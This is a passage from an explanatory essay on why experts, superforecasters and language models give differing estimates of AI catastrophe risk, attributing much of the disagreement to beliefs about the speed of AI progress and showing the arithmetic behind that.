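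These groups are also subject to selection. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they may resemble safety researchers. The panel's computer scientists overlap with the profession that AI Impacts surveys. Superforecasters are outside both fields, but they earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years. Forecasters do well on such questions by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which is a good rule for most questions but could fail badly on this one.

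Language models are an even less useful check on the 10% estimate. Kauk found a median of 10% across the 241 models, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, far less variation than among human experts. But the models probably learned that figure partly from published surveys of experts, so their estimates add little independent support.

The panel's answers are better evidence about why people disagree than about who is right. The experts' median rises from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. That increase, 1.69 in log-odds, is larger than the gap between machine-learning researchers and safety leaders, so a disagreement about the speed of AI progress could produce a gap of that size even among people who agree about everything else. Suppose two people accept both of the panel's conditional figures and consider only these two scenarios. If one gives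 rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the other gives it a 75% chance, their estimate is 8%. Their odds differ by a factor of three, as do the odds of the two professions' medians.

The panel's own view of the speed of progress cannot complete the calculation, because the 23% figure for rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is a forecast of other people's judgments. It is the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute reworded its report to make this clear after criticism. Within the summit group, beliefs about timing explained only a little of the variation in risk estimates, so speed is unlikely to account for the whole gap. But speed is the one part of the disagreement that events will settle within a few years, regardless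 of who went into which field.
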